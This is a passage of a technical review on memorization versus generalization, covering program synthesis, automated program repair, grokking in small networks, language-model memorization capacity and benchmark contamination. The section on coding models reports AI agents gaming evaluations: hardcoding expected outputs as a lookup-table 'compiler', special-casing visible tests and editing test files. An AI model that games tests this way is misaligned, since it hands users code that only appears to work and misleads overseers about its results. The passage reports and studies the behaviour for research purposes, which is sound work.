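| Inequalities | 19 | 0.32 s |
| Addition and subtraction | 57 | 2.49 s |
| Multiplication by a constant | 57 | 2.48 s |
| Multiplication of variables | 76 | 55.3 s |
| All integer arithmetic | 88 | 68.0 s |

LoopInvGen found the same invariant in the third and fifth languages, but in the fifth it first tried conditions such as $x^2y > 1$ that had little to do with the loop.

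Padhi and colleagues also proved that no search method can avoid this problem. Suppose a language can express every yes/no rule on 1,024 questions, and the search may see at most ten counterexamples. There are about $10^{33}$ possible sequences of up to ten counterexamples. A deterministic search makes one proposal after each sequence, so it can propose at most $10^{33}$ of the language's $2^{1024}$ rules. It will never find most of them, even with the most helpful counterexamples.

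Their remedy is to search less expressive languages as well. The simplest version runs several copies of a tool in parallel, each with a different language, and takes the first solution found. A second version, hybrid enumeration, combines the languages in a single search. It ranks an expression of $k$ symbols from a language with $c$ different symbols by $c^k$, lowest first. The base-2 logarithm of this is $k \log_2 c$, the number of bits needed to write the expression in that language. Five symbols from a language of 8 take 15 bits and come before four symbols from a language of 16, which take 16. Hybrid enumeration is therefore close to a search by description length, in which each symbol takes more bits when the language has more symbols. On the competition's tasks, it solved 117 in 429 seconds, while the specially tuned winner had solved 115 in 2,191 seconds.

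The checker in these experiments catches every wrong program, so overfitting slows the search but never leads to a wrong result. With a fixed test suite, the search would return the first wrong program that passes instead of rejecting it and continuing. Padhi and colleagues note that their definition of overfitting doesn't apply to synthesis from examples alone, where any program that fits counts as a solution. They cite Inala and Singh's finding that starting with a limited language and gradually enriching it also helps in that setting, where the search then needs significantly fewer examples to find programs that do well on new data.

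### Repairs that delete code

Automated repair starts with a program that fails at least one test. A tool generates edited versions and accepts one that passes the whole test suite. GenProg, RSRepair and AE were prominent tools of this kind, and their developers reported many successful repairs on a collection of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked the patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*:

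| Tool | Reported repairs | Defects with a patch that passes | Defects with a correct patch | Passing patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |

Most of the reported repairs didn't even pass the tests properly. Some test scripts checked only whether the program ended without an error code, not its output. A program can pass such a test by stopping immediately.

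The great majority of the patches that produced the right outputs amounted to deleting a line or block of code, or inserting a statement that exits a function or the program early. The failing test passed because the faulty code no longer ran, and the other tests didn't use the functionality that the patches removed. Some patches removed security checks. Such a patch is a shortcut rule rather than a table, because it stores no answers.

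Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, at least as many as any of the three more elaborate tools.

They also added tests that exposed the faults in GenProg's incorrect patches and ran it again on those defects, but it produced no patches. The stronger tests ruled out the incorrect patches, but GenProg could only rearrange code already in the program, and the correct patch was often not among its candidates. Another tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg's contained only 3 of those. Better tests can make a search return the general program only if that program is in its search space.

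### Scoring repairs on held-out tests

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues measured how much such patches overfit. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small C programs from an introductory course. Each program had two independent suites of 6 to 10 tests, one written by the instructor and one produced mostly by a test generator. GenProg and TrpAutoRepair (another name for RSRepair) used the instructor's suite to find patches, and the other suite served as held-out tests.

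GenProg found a passing patch for 60% of the programs and TrpAutoRepair for 57%. The median patch from either tool passed 75% of the held-out tests, and the average was 69% for GenProg and 72% for TrpAutoRepair. Patches did worse if the tools saw only part of the instructor's suite. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break something than to fix it. The students' own corrections overfitted too, and the difference between students and tools was not significant.

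One assignment was to return the median of three numbers. A student's program failed only when the third number was the median and the first was larger than the second. In an experiment that used the generated tests to guide the repair, GenProg returned a patch with the rule "if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third". Only one of the six tests, (2, 0, 1), has a second number smaller than its first, and the rule gives the right answer for it. But for (6, 2, 8) the rule returns 8 instead of 6. The patched program passes all six tests, but it is wrong for two of the six possible orders of three different numbers, while the student's program was wrong for only one.

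### How these searches treat length

None of these tools measures description length in bits. TrpAutoRepair tries only patches with a single edit, which strictly limits their length. GenProg ranks candidates by the tests they pass and removes unnecessary edits after finding a patch. Smith and colleagues compared GenProg's patches before and after this removal step and found no significant difference in overfitting.

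A random search can still favour short patches without an explicit penalty, where length is naturally measured as the number of bits needed to specify the patch given the old program. Suppose a program has 10,000 statements, and a tool first chooses at random between deleting a statement and copying one to another place. Specifying a deletion takes $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13$ bits, and specifying a copy takes about 27, since the patch must identify both the statement and its new position. Each particular deletion then comes up once in 20,000 attempts on average, and each particular copy once in 200 million, so the random choice acts as a length prior. Real tools concentrate on the statements that failing tests run, but that raises both chances by the same factor.

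The correct patch may be longer still, because it often contains new logic. A search that favours short patches is then more likely to choose a deletion, unless the tests rule deletions out. In 2017, Yang and colleagues tried to strengthen the tests with Opad, which generates extra ones and checks for crashes and memory errors. Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches from several tools, including Kali. Another approach is to change the order of the search. Prophet, a tool that Qi and colleagues describe, gives priority to patches that resemble successful human ones, and it correctly repaired 14 of the 105 defects.

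### Coding models and visible tests

A coding model can also write code that only works on the tests it sees. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls this visible-test overfitting and defines it as behaviour specialized to test details such as sample inputs, expected strings or file names. The definition covers both lookup tables and shortcut rules.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) built *SpecBench* to measure the difference between scores on visible and held-out tests. It has 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating system. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features in ways that the written specification also requires. Each task has an average of 59 visible and 93 held-out tests. The models tested included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6.

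Nearly all the models scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but their held-out scores varied widely. The largest gap between the two scores was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points on those with more than 25,000 lines. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero, and giving the models more attempts did not reliably reduce it.

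The clearest case of memorizing was a C "compiler" that was really a 2,900-line table of the expected output for each visible test program. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same search had earlier produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search kept the table because it ranked candidates by their score on the visible tests.

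The table was also shorter than the genuine compiler, as the theory predicts for a test suite well below the break-even size. If the task had the average 59 visible tests, the table took about 49 lines per test and would have become longer than the compiler at about 160 tests. A compiler that passed every test would probably be longer than 7,900 lines, so the true break-even size is likely higher.

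Deliberate exploits like this were rare. Much more often, a model wrote separate code for each feature, and the features didn't work together. One database program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores "reward hacking", but part of it comes from failed attempts to write a general program, so the gap doesn't measure how often models special-case the tests.

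Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for cheating more directly in *EvilGenie*, where agents could easily hardcode the test cases or edit the test files. They found explicit cheating by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A language model that read the code detected clear cases very effectively, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. Zhao and colleagues also cite a 2026 benchmark by Thaman in which additional reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%, though this rate includes exploits other than special-casing tests.

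These studies mostly used held-out tests to score finished programs, so they don't show whether models would cheat less if those tests were used to choose which program to keep. In the compiler example, at least, selecting by the held-out score would have favoured the genuine compiler. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but on the C compiler task it grew by 25 points.

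Coding models write code that resembles what they learned in training, and they can use a specification as well as the tests. The search around them ranks programs by score. Neither the models nor the search uses description length to choose programs, so although their results can show that a visible test suite fails to exclude wrong programs, they can't show that a preference for short programs would select the same ones.

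### Does shortness select the wrong program?

The theory predicts that a search for short programs will return a short wrong program if the test is too weak to exclude it. Program synthesis confirms this most directly, because its search actually goes in order of size. When the task is to find the larger of two numbers, the search reaches $x+y$ before a correct program and keeps it unless an example rules it out.

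The repair results agree with the prediction, but they don't isolate the effect of length. Deletions are short, but they also make up much of what these tools can do, and the tools often couldn't produce the correct patch at any length. Shortening GenProg's patches made no difference to overfitting, but this was done after the search had chosen them. A proper experiment would keep the tests and the set of possible patches fixed and vary only the penalty for length.

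The link with length is even weaker for coding models. Many of the failures were long programs with most of the required features. A search for the shortest passing program might have returned something quite different.

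## Memorizing and generalizing in small trained networks

A neural network starts with random weights, and gradient descent changes them in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, a measure of how badly the network does on the training examples. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Unlike a search through programs in order of length, this procedure never compares the lengths of two solutions. The number of weights doesn't change either, so a network takes up as much disk space after memorizing the answers as after learning the rule. Only measurements can show whether training favours simple solutions.

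Small networks are convenient for measuring memorization and generalization because researchers can pick a task with a known rule, train a network on some of its questions and hold back the rest as new questions. The training set corresponds to the fixed test in a program search.

### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels of the training data with random ones and trained several standard networks on the result. They kept the networks' size, settings and training method the same as for the true labels. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new data.

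Earlier theory had suggested that a network with enough capacity to memorize its data would mostly do so. But such networks do well on new data when the labels are real, as Freeborn (2026) recounts in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*. So the number of weights doesn't determine whether a network memorizes or generalizes. The counting bound doesn't settle the question either, because modern networks can express so many functions that such bounds become uninformative, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues found that explicit penalties, such as a penalty on large weights, can improve generalization but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

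### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues described a delayed form of generalization, which they named grokking. A network first memorizes its training data while still doing badly on new questions. After much more training on the same data, it becomes accurate on new questions too.

A typical task is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 60 plus 70 is 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. There are 113² = 12,769 possible questions, and each answer takes about 6.8 bits to store, so a complete list of answers takes about 87,000 bits.

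Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 how a small transformer solves this task after grokking. The network turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and compares the sum with the angle for each possible answer. For the question $a + b$, the score of answer $c$ is

$$\sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right),$$

where the sum is over a few whole numbers $k$. For the right answer, every cosine is 1. With $k = 1$ alone, the next number up would score 0.998, which is hard to tell from 1. With $k = 50$ it scores −0.94, so a few different values of $k$ make the right answer stand out. This method stores no individual answers and works for all 12,769 questions.

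### Why a network gives up a memorized solution

A network that already gets every training example right seems to have nothing left to learn. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* why training continues to change it. They use "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns a question into a score, or logit, for each possible answer. The network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, and training minimizes

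$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}P^2.$$

The cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{x-ent}}$ is low when the network gives the right answers a high probability. $P$ is the weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The second term is a penalty called weight decay, with strength $\alpha$.

Cross-entropy keeps falling after the network gets every answer right. If the correct logit exceeds each of the other 112 by $m$, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1 + 112e^{-m})$, which is 0.56 for $m = 5$ and 0.005 for $m = 10$. Training therefore keeps pushing the logits up, which usually requires larger weights, while weight decay shrinks them. A circuit is more efficient if it produces larger logits with the same weight norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, training can reduce the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorizing circuit.

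On this account, grokking needs three conditions: the network has both kinds of circuit available, the generalizing one is more efficient, and the generalizing one develops more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked that these conditions are sufficient with a simulation of only two circuits, each a fixed table with an adjustable strength. One table was right on all questions, and the other was right on the training questions and confidently wrong on the rest. With all three conditions in place, the simulation showed grokking's typical delay. When they made the generalizing table less efficient, it never became dominant. When both tables could grow equally fast, the simulation generalized without a delay.

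The theory doesn't explain why generalizing circuits develop more slowly. It also relies on weight decay, but grokking can happen without weight decay, though more slowly and less readily. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has some other effect that also favours efficient circuits.

### The critical data size

When an example is added to the training set, a circuit that already gives the right answer doesn't have to change, but one that gives a wrong answer needs extra weight norm to fit the example. A memorizing circuit should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while a generalizing circuit's efficiency should stay the same. At some critical training set size the two are equally efficient, and below that size weight decay favours the memorizing circuit.

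Varma and colleagues tested this on clock addition with a one-layer transformer. They measured memorizing on its own in networks trained on random answers, and generalizing in networks trained on large data sets, where the cosine method accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. As predicted, the memorizing networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logits when there were more examples, and the generalizing networks did not. However, efficiency varied a lot between random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

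The theory also predicts that a network can lose its ability to generalize. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 questions until they got every answer right, then continued training on a small subset. When the subset was small enough, the networks kept their perfect score on it but got most of the other questions wrong. Accuracy on those other questions fell from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of subset sizes. Changing the strength of weight decay barely moved this range, as the theory predicts, since it affects both circuits alike. The same loss occurred on many other small arithmetic and symmetry tasks.

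Near the critical dataset size, a network may end up using both circuits. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training examples, at least six networks improved long after fitting the training set but stopped at partial accuracy, such as 83%. Others paused partway, including one trained on 1,532 examples that stayed at about 55% for 10 million passes through the data before it reached 100%.

### How far the break-even analogy goes

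The critical data size resembles the break-even size of a program search, since in both cases only memorizing requires more resources with each added question. Varma and colleagues' networks kept about 70% accuracy when retrained on 800 to 1,000 examples. Storing that many answers takes roughly 5,500 to 6,800 bits, so if training penalized each bit used, the generalizing circuit would take up about the same number.

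Training penalizes weight norm, which is different from the amount of information the weights store. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference with a single positive weight. If the weight can be at most $\lambda$ and has a precision of $\delta$, it can store about $\log_2(\lambda/\delta)$ bits. Halving $\lambda$ cuts the largest possible weight-decay penalty to a quarter but removes only one bit, which the network can recover by halving $\delta$ too. A circuit with a small norm can therefore still store a lot of information.

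The critical size also depends on the network's history. One of Varma and colleagues' networks, starting from random weights, needed about 2,000 examples to reach about 70% accuracy, more than twice as many as the networks that had already generalized. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification. A program search, by contrast, has a fixed break-even size on a given test, whatever the search did before.

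When the training set is above the break-even size, a search for the shortest program can't return one that memorizes every answer. But a network trained on a set above the critical size usually memorizes first, and continues to until the generalizing circuit has developed. This delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks, so if training stops early, the network will still be memorizing even when the training set is well above the critical size.

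Neither threshold excludes shortcut rules. Varma and colleagues' account assumes that no circuits fall between the efficient, generalizing kind and the inefficient, memorizing kind. But they expect realistic tasks such as language modelling to involve many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds.

### Measuring description length during training

Since weight norm is a poor guide to description length, DeMoss and colleagues estimated the length by compressing the weights. Ordinary compression gives a poor estimate because much of the information in the weights is noise from the random start and training. They therefore looked for a coarser set of weights that changed the network's loss by less than a chosen amount, and compressed that. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those produced by simpler methods.

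On tasks such as modular multiplication, the network's compressed size rose while the network memorized its training examples and fell as it began to generalize. Networks trained without a complexity penalty kept a high compressed size and did not generalize during the experiment. DeMoss and colleagues found the same rise and fall at every compression tolerance they tried, though larger tolerances gave smaller compressed sizes.

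The size of a compressed file is only an upper limit on description length, and the true length may be far lower. Training programs usually generate their random numbers from a short seed, and a short rule produces all the answers in these tasks. A program containing the training code, the rule and the seed could reproduce the network's weights at any stage, including when the network has memorized the training set. The true complexity of the weights may therefore hardly rise during training, even though the size that a practical compressor can achieve without rerunning the training rises and falls.

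The experiment also doesn't establish that lower complexity causes generalization. The penalties that helped the networks generalize also made them more compressible, and DeMoss and colleagues designed a new penalty to do this. Their results show only that the two changes happen together.

### Predicting which networks will grok

A network's size affects how fast it memorizes. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (May 2026), Song and Ye use this relationship to predict the size at which grokking begins. They trained two-layer transformers on half of all possible modular division questions for ten prime moduli between 97 and 139.

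In an initial capacity test, networks trained on random answers could store about 0.785 bits per weight. The task with 113 hours has 6,328 training examples with about 43,300 bits of answers, so memorizing them should take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that solved this task had slightly fewer weights than that, so their solution was more compact than the list of answers.

Grokking does not begin as soon as a network is large enough to memorize the training set. Many networks above that size generalized without any delay. Song and Ye propose that memorizing and generalizing run at the same time, and the faster one finishes first. For each network size, they measured how many passes through the data it took to memorize a set of random answers as large as the training set, and how many it took to reach 99% accuracy on new division questions. Larger networks did both faster, but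 memorizing sped up more. According to a curve fitted to these measurements, a network takes about 3,100 passes to memorize random answers that fill half its capacity, but 37 if they fill a tenth. Grokking should begin at the size where memorizing becomes as fast as generalizing.

Predicted and observed sizes had almost the same order across the ten primes, with a rank correlation of 0.988. But grokking typically began at a size 32% below the prediction. If the prediction was 100,000 weights, for example, it would begin at about 68,000. (Song and Ye counted a size only if all ten networks of that size, with different random starts, showed a delay.) The gap also changed with the training settings. In a separate experiment with six primes, the observed size was this share of the predicted one:

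| Weight decay | Primes with both sizes known | Median observed size, as a share of prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 26% |
| 0.01 | 3 | 22% |
| 0.03 | 4 | 34% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 6 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% |

The method therefore needs recalibrating for each setting. It also uses a time to generalize taken from the same training runs as the delay it is meant to predict, so its forecast isn't fully independent.

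In a stronger test, Song and Ye extended their fitted curves to larger primes. The curves never cross for primes above about 168, so no network size should consistently grok there. Some sizes still did at 173, 181 and 191, but none of those tested did at 193, 197 or 199. Many of these networks generalized without memorizing first, so less grokking here doesn't mean less generalization.

### When more data slows learning

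More examples make memorizing harder, but they don't always make a rule faster to learn. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No), also from May 2026, reports this. In its main task, which comes from genetics, a small transformer receives two five-letter strings and has to produce a 6-by-6 table of scores for aligning them. Each inner entry depends on three neighbouring entries and on whether two letters match.

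The networks learned this rule in the fewest training steps from a data set of intermediate size. With larger sets, up to 100,000 examples, they needed more steps to reach the same accuracy on new strings. On three-digit multiplication, by contrast, extra data first sped up learning and then made little difference. Although larger sets took more steps on the alignment task, they took fewer passes through the data. Each step used 160 examples, so one pass took about 31 steps with 5,000 examples and 625 with 100,000.

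Near the training-set size at which the networks began to generalize, adding examples even helped them fit the training set sooner. To find out why, So and colleagues appended four random bits to each answer. The networks learned the score tables and the random bits at about the same pace on small training sets, but on large ones they fitted the tables first, even though each table has 36 entries. A partly learned rule explained much of the tables, whereas each set of random bits had to be memorized separately.

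So and colleagues then asked what makes a rule easy to learn, using rows of 20 cells that are each 0 or 1. A rule determines the next value of each cell from its left neighbour $a$, its own value $b$ and its right neighbour $c$. In Python, two of these rules can be written as:

```
Rule 150: a^b^c
Rule 110: b^c|b&~a
```

The networks learned Rule 110 quickly, but within the time allowed they rarely generalized on Rule 150, which has the shorter expression. Rule 150 returns 1 if an odd number of the three cells are 1, so knowing any two of them doesn't help predict the result. Rule 110 returns 1 in five of the eight possible cases, so always guessing 1 is right 62.5% of the time, and looking at one or two cells improves the guess. Gradient descent can start from such partial rules and refine them. A search for the shortest program wouldn't need these intermediate steps, since it tests each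 complete program.

This also suggests why extra data can slow learning. Under Rule 90, which is `a^c`, a single cell doesn't help predict the result on average. In a small random sample, some cells happen to be slightly predictive, but this effect shrinks as the sample grows. To create such hints deliberately, So and colleagues trained networks only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. On large training sets, the networks then learned Rule 90 in substantially fewer steps, even though the new questions still came from all possible rows. The restriction also changed other properties of the data, and So and colleagues haven't measured comparable hints in the alignment task.

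### A measured preference for simple functions

Networks may favour simple functions even before training. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, using networks that take seven bits and output yes or no, which gives 128 possible inputs and $2^{128}$ possible functions. They gave a ten-layer network random weights 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. They measured how well each function's list of 128 outputs compresses, as a substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

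With the usual small starting weights, a function of complexity $K$ appeared with a probability roughly proportional to $2^{-K}$. This has the same form as the length prior, though nobody had built that prior into the network. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows like $2^K$, so the two effects cancel and each level of complexity is about equally likely.

A slightly weaker preference for simplicity would be much less effective. If the probability fell like $2^{-0.9K}$, the functions at one level of complexity would together be $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely to appear as those 100 bits simpler. Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference by making the random starting weights larger. They estimate that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average one, but complex functions dominated because there were so many of them.

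They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs until the networks got all 64 right, and tested them on the other 64. There are $2^{64}$ functions that fit the training answers, and one picked at random does no better than guessing on the test inputs. The network with the stronger bias toward simple functions made far fewer errors than the other on simple target functions, but both did badly on very complex ones. Larger starting weights also led to more errors in recognizing handwritten digits and small photographs, though these tasks are too large for the same calculations.

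In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues discarded every solution above a chosen complexity. Errors were lowest when this limit equalled the complexity of the target. Raising the limit further steadily increased the errors of a learner that picked solutions at random, but barely affected the network with the strong preference for simplicity. This preference can thus have much the same effect as an explicit limit on complexity.

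These probabilities are for random weights, but real networks are trained. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) had earlier found that gradient descent arrives at particular functions about as often as drawing random weights until they fit the training data. Mingard and colleagues also found close agreement between the two methods in their small networks. They allow that training may add other biases, which they expect to be important in large models. The results of So and colleagues suggest one such bias, toward rules that can be learned in stages.

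A preference for simplicity helps generalization only if the target is simple in the same sense. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* acknowledges that the preference probably makes generalization worse on more random data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the target's simplicity is an assumption about the data, not a theorem, and their objection also applies to explanations based on the weight norm or description length of an individual network. Mingard and colleagues partly answer it by varying the preference and the target separately in experiments, but their results confirm that the benefit depends on the target.

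A preference for simple functions can also select shortcut rules. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a trivial solution to a problem that has puzzled engineers for decades probably relies on superficial features. Such a solution may pass a test on new questions from the same source but fail when conditions change. Mingard and colleagues' networks show this tendency on a small scale. The function they found most often was simpler than the target when the preference for simplicity was stronger, while the functions they found with the weaker preference were usually more complex.

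## Stored answers and general procedures in large language models

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a huge collection of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. That text may include questions and answers from tests that people later give the model. A high score can therefore come from stored answers, a method for working out the answers, or a mixture of both.

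### How much a model can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much models memorize from data with no pattern to learn. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, each picked at random from 2,048 possibilities, so every sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. They then trained models of GPT-2's design, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters (the adjustable weights), on different numbers of these sequences. A model that has memorized a sequence assigns higher probabilities to the tokens in it, and a compression program that uses those probabilities needs fewer bits to store the sequence. The number of bits saved is the amount memorized.

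Models with enough room memorized small sets completely. On larger sets, the total memorized levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Giving each parameter 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Training doesn't find the best possible weights, so the true capacity may be higher. The figure also depends on the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter, and Song and Ye's small networks stored only about 0.8.

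At 3.6 bits per parameter, storing the answers to a test takes very few parameters. The AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 problems a year counting both versions, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Two years of answers come to about 600 bits, which about 170 parameters could store. If the 3.6-bit figure holds for larger models, one with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion yes/no answers.

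The model must also connect each answer with its question, but this need not add much storage. Hazy Research's *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (2025) describes hand-built network layers that store $F$ facts in a number of bits proportional to $F \log F$. For some ways of representing the questions, this matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant factor.

So a test's length does little to keep a large model from memorizing it. The pressure against memorizing comes from the rest of the training data. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At four characters per token and one bit per character, that text contains about 60 trillion bits, roughly 2,000 times the model's capacity.

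### When the data exceed the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with text from the web, after removing duplicates. A model can predict real text well without having memorized it, so they compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. Only the bits that the model saves beyond the reference count as memorized. If the reference gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the model gives it 1 in 2, the model has memorized about 9 bits. If both models can work out $2^{100}$, almost none of the answer counts as memorized.

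As the training set grew, the amount the model memorized rose to its capacity and then fell. Error on new text increased as the size of the set approached that capacity and dropped quickly once the set exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each passage has to share information between passages, which leads it to learn general patterns. They call the change "grokking", though here it comes from adding data rather than from training longer on the same data.

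Even models trained on the largest datasets could continue some training passages word for word. They did so about as often with passages they had never seen, so they were predicting the continuations rather than recalling them.

These results are averages over text without duplicates. A popular benchmark may appear on many websites, and its answers would take up a tiny part of a large model's capacity. The capacity limit means that a model can't have stored all its training text, but it could still have stored a particular test.

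### Arithmetic with many narrow rules

Research on arithmetic shows in more detail what models learn instead of storing answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 complete questions such as "226 − 68 =". The models had to give the answer as the next token, without writing out any working.

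The smaller Llama 3 model could easily have stored a table of addition answers. It represents every whole number up to 1,000 as a single token. About 500,000 additions have a sum in that range, and their answers contain about 5 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the table would fill about 1.4 million of the model's 8 billion parameters.

To find the parts that do the arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on one question, replaced the output of a single component with its output for another question, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers changed. The components they found account for 96% of the model's performance on these questions. In the smaller Llama 3, a few of these components copy information about the numbers and the operation to the last position in the text, and layers in the second half of the network turn it into an answer.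 About 200 neurons in each of those layers are enough to do this, or 3,200 in total for each of the four operations.

Many of these neurons follow simple rules. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Another kind responds when the first number is even. Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. For example, if a second neuron raised the scores of numbers that end in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would be raised by both. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". Their sorting procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule.

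They tested the explanation by switching neurons off. Switching off the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the questions that rule covers by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and lowered accuracy less on other questions. In Pythia, switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to match the question, reduced accuracy to almost zero.

The rules also help to explain errors. On average, more of the smaller Llama 3's rule neurons applied to the questions it got wrong than to the ones it got right, but on the questions it got wrong, those neurons together added slightly less to the score of the correct answer.

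Pythia used rules of this kind from the earliest stage at which it was good at arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that it had used a different method first, but they didn't examine earlier stages.

Each of these rules resembles a shortcut rule. Together they cover far more questions than any one of them, but they still make mistakes, unlike column-by-column addition. Nikankin and colleagues caution that they defined the types of rule themselves, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently. A model can also carry digits from column to column if it writes out its working, which this experiment didn't allow.

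### A giant table of shallow circuits

A LessWrong post from March 2026, *llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits*, proposes a similar picture for everything language models do. Its author had expected in 2019 that systems as capable as today's would relentlessly pursue goals, and was struck that they seem capable without being built like agents. The post suggests that a model contains an enormous number of short calculations, or circuits, and selects among them using features it can detect quickly. In this picture, circuits share neurons, and one circuit's output can be another's input.

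They are shallow because a model can do only a limited number of sequential steps for each token. GPT-3's layers have to add 12,288 numbers together, which takes 14 levels of addition when done in pairs. Each of its 96 layers does several such sums in sequence, so GPT-3 performs thousands of sequential steps per token.

The author guesses that a model with a trillion parameters holds fewer than a quadrillion circuits. One reader replied that the post wildly overestimates how many circuits can overlap, because they have to fit into the weights as well as the neurons. The capacity measurements support this reply. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion parameters hold 3.6 trillion bits, or 0.0036 bits for each of a quadrillion circuits. Even if all 16 bits of a 16-bit weight were usable, each circuit would get only 0.016 bits. Either the model holds far fewer than a quadrillion circuits, or the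 circuits share nearly all of their content.

The same reader expects the circuits to be shorter than the post assumes and to run in long chains, with each circuit's output determining which one runs next. A large enough structure like this could behave much like an agent. Another reader compares it to the human brain, where crude mechanisms produce individual thoughts that together achieve impressive things. The post concedes that long written reasoning allows far more sequential steps, and that this may make its whole argument moot.

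The post also argues that a model's memory is limited because each token it writes passes on only about 10 bits. Readers objected that a model can also use its internal results for earlier tokens, which hold much more information.

A shallow circuit can also implement a general method. In a reply, the author gave the example of the clock-addition network, which needed only one layer to do this.

Researchers have measured the narrow rules only for short arithmetic questions in a few models, and switching the rules off showed that the models depend on them. The claim that all of a model's abilities work this way is an interpretation. No experiment in the post counts the circuits or shows how a model selects them. Freeborn's "fractured understanding hypothesis" is also an interpretation. It holds that deep learning systems often split their competence into fragments, each reliable in a limited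 area. Freeborn's examples are mostly small networks with well-defined tasks, and he leaves language models for separate treatment.

*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes a more testable version: a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. Slightly changing the rules of chess, for instance, should hurt a model's play more than a person's. But the theory needs a measure of similarity that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. Otherwise, any success could count as proof that the training data contained something similar.

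### What happens when the questions change

If a model has stored a test's answers, changing the questions should lower its score. *Putnam-AXIOM* (2025) measures this effect using problems from the Putnam competition for university students and equivalent altered versions. To simulate a leak, its developers gave a model extra training on the original problems. The model's accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the originals but only from 12% to 33% on the altered versions, so the gap grew from 11 points to 47.

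Test problems have probably leaked into some models' training data. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) looked for signs that four small open models had memorized MATH, a set of competition problems. The four models scored between 26% and 71% on its measure of contamination, compared with 15% for the older Pythia-1.4B. The paper found similar signs for GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but these signs disappeared when the questions gave the arithmetic operators new meanings.

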